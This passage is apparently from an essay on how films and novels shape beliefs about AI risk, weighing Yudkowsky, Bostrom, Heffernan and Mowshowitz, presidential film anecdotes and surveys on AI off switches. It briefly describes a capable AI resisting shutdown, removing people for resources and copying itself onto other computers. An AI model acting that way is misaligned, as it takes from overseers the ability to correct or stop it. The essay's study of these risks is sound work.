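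Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion with a film, even to criticise it. He counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose a claim as specific as the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, starts at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are still only one to four, but another 10 bits would raise them to 256 to one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to justify considering that claim instead of countless others, and anyone who begins by asking whether the film is right is considering it without that evidence.

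Yudkowsky complains that people treat a film as a precedent, as if it had happened on some other planet, even though few viewers believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date *Terminator 2* gives for Skynet's nuclear war. He caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a weak-looking character in a Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was treating a fictional man as real.

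Bostrom calls a related mistake good-story bias, the tendency to think a scenario more likely because it makes a better story. He argues that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people should suspect that they overrate dramatic scenarios and should shift some of their confidence towards boring ones.

The evidence for this is indirect. *Not Built to Think About AI* relies on a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed 16 times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. Vivid deaths come to mind more easily, so people think there are more of them. But those were real deaths that people had heard about, and the study didn't test whether a film that everyone knows is fictional has the same effect.

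Someone who accepts that the bias exists still has to decide how far to correct for it. Bayes' rule helps here:

odds after seeing the film = odds before × P(human wins in the film | people could win) / P(human wins in the film | people could not win)

If writers choose endings to please audiences, the human is as likely to win on screen whether or not people could really win, so the film shouldn't change our estimate of the real odds. Someone who would have given people a 10% chance, and suspects that films have raised this to 40%, should go back to 10% but no lower, because a pleasing ending isn't evidence against a human win either.

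A war against robots makes a better film than either sudden extinction or the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which organisations spend decades adopting a useful technology. People who have seen too many films could therefore overestimate both how likely such a war is and how likely humans would be to win it.

### What stories are good for

One reply to Yudkowsky is that most writers aren't trying to forecast anything. The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan reads *R.U.R.* as an attack on an industrial system that treats people as the cheapest available labour (Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*). Elephant in the Lab's *AI science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* suggests that if someone filmed Kafka's *The Trial* today, the court that persecutes Josef K. without naming his offence would probably become an inscrutable AI. A viewer who used that film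 to estimate how likely AI courts are would have missed the point. This reply defends the writers, but it doesn't help viewers who treat fiction as a forecast anyway.

Another reply is that a story can make a possibility clear enough to examine. Someone who assumes that every AI must run in one building will see the mistake after watching *Terminator 3*, and can then ask whether real software would spread that way, a question the film doesn't answer. Yudkowsky himself uses fiction for this purpose in *That Alien Message* and in the story of human extinction in the book he wrote with Soares. This is consistent with his complaint as long as the argument holds without the plot.

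Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a third use in *Mission Impossible*, treating *Dead Reckoning* as evidence about the people who made and watched it. The film shows that the Entity can predict and outmanoeuvre everyone, then has Hunt get the key anyway, as if by magic. Nobody in the film suggests shutting down the internet, and Mowshowitz didn't see any review raise the idea. He takes this as a sign of how badly people might think in a real emergency. This is rather weak evidence, though, because a studio has good reasons to ignore dull solutions. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise came up with data-centre isolation and shutdown switches within two hours.

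### The claim that the fear comes from fiction

Heffernan argues that the fear of superintelligence began in novels, and that AI researchers have used stories in place of scientific evidence ever since.

Her best example is Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872). Its characters fear that machines will evolve and take over, so they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler explained that he was showing how a bad analogy can sound convincing. Turing nevertheless cited the novel in 1951, when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Good recommended taking science fiction seriously.

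Heffernan thinks people in the AI industry worry about rogue machines because they can't face their own responsibility for environmental and social damage. She also cites critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as surveillance, biased data and the concentration of wealth.

Fiction and AI research have a long shared history. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that fiction is more closely entwined with AI research than with other technical fields. Beard and Torres (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe speculative fiction as a continuing influence on the study of existential risk.

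But where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Turing gave reasons for his conclusion in the passage Heffernan quotes. The machines would not die, he wrote, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He mentioned Butler only afterward, to illustrate the conclusion. Wiener told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, but his warning that a fast machine could do harm before its operator noticed also owed a good deal to watching programs play draughts.

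People can also make the argument without a story. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, asks whether we can be sure that entities smarter than us, with goals of their own, will act for our good. *Not Built to Think About AI* adds a reason for doubt. An AI that wanted only to maximise oil production would have a motive to remove people even if it didn't hate them, because it could use the resources they need and would expect them to resist. Heffernan could still reject the premises, and she does point out that artificial general intelligence did not exist when she was writing. But whether the premises are true is a question about machines, and tracing who read *Erewhon* can't answer it.

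Having roots in fiction isn't enough to discredit either the fear of a far more capable AI or the hope that somebody will write a clever virus at the last minute to stop it. If it were, the hope would be discredited at least as much as the fear.

### Presidents and their films

The best-known claims about fiction's influence on AI policy concern two American presidents. An aide to Joe Biden told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, and that it added to his worries about AI. Mowshowitz thought this important enough to republish his own remarks on the film. A reader of the republished post called the idea that *Mission: Impossible* led to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "my favorite conspiracy theory".

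The story that the film influenced Biden's order rests on one aide's impression. Biden had already joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film came out. The film may have made a worry he already had more vivid, but there is no evidence that the order would have been different without it.

The journalist Fred Kaplan gives a more detailed account of Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983, and a few days later he asked his most senior general whether somebody could break into the military's computers like that. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

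The film probably did prompt the question, but the answer came from experts who had been worried for years. The film's writers had asked one of them, Willis Ware of RAND, whether their plot was plausible. So a real warning seems to have reached the president through the film. And it concerned a teenager breaking into a computer, not whether people could control a machine cleverer than themselves.

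Mowshowitz's readers also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, but he took from it what he already believed, that America needed a strong deterrent to prevent such a war.

All three are anecdotes about one president, and we can't know what he would have done without seeing the film. Research on AI narratives hasn't yet provided better evidence. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted 300 fictional and non-fictional accounts of AI into four groups of hopes and fears, and argued that such stories have influenced how people develop and regulate the technology. Heffernan objects that mixing fiction with non-fiction hides the difference between them. A catalogue of stories also can't show how much they change people's minds. Researchers could test this by showing some people a film in which a hero's virus beats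 the AI, showing others an unrelated film, and asking both groups a few months later how likely they think a real victory would be. The persuasion experiments of 2026 used much the same design to study conversations with chatbots.

### Surveys about the off switch

Surveys show that many people are worried about AI, which suggests that films haven't made the public complacent. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. About a quarter were not concerned at all.

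The survey figure closest to the subject of the films is from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This measures only their desire for a switch, which could come from trust that it would work or from fear that there isn't one. A "guaranteed" switch is also, by definition, free of the difficulty that Turing's critics and OpenAI's staff ran into.

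Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. When researchers asked those who disagreed to explain why, the most common answer, given by about 36%, was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. Some of the others may have been confident that people could defeat a dangerous AI, but that was not the leading objection.

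There seem to be few direct figures on how confident the public or experts are that a dangerous AI could be switched off. To measure this, a pollster would have to ask whether an AI's developers could turn it off in time if it became dangerous, and then ask the same about an AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is the main reason to expect a capable AI to resist its off switch, though some of the other experts may know it by another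 name.
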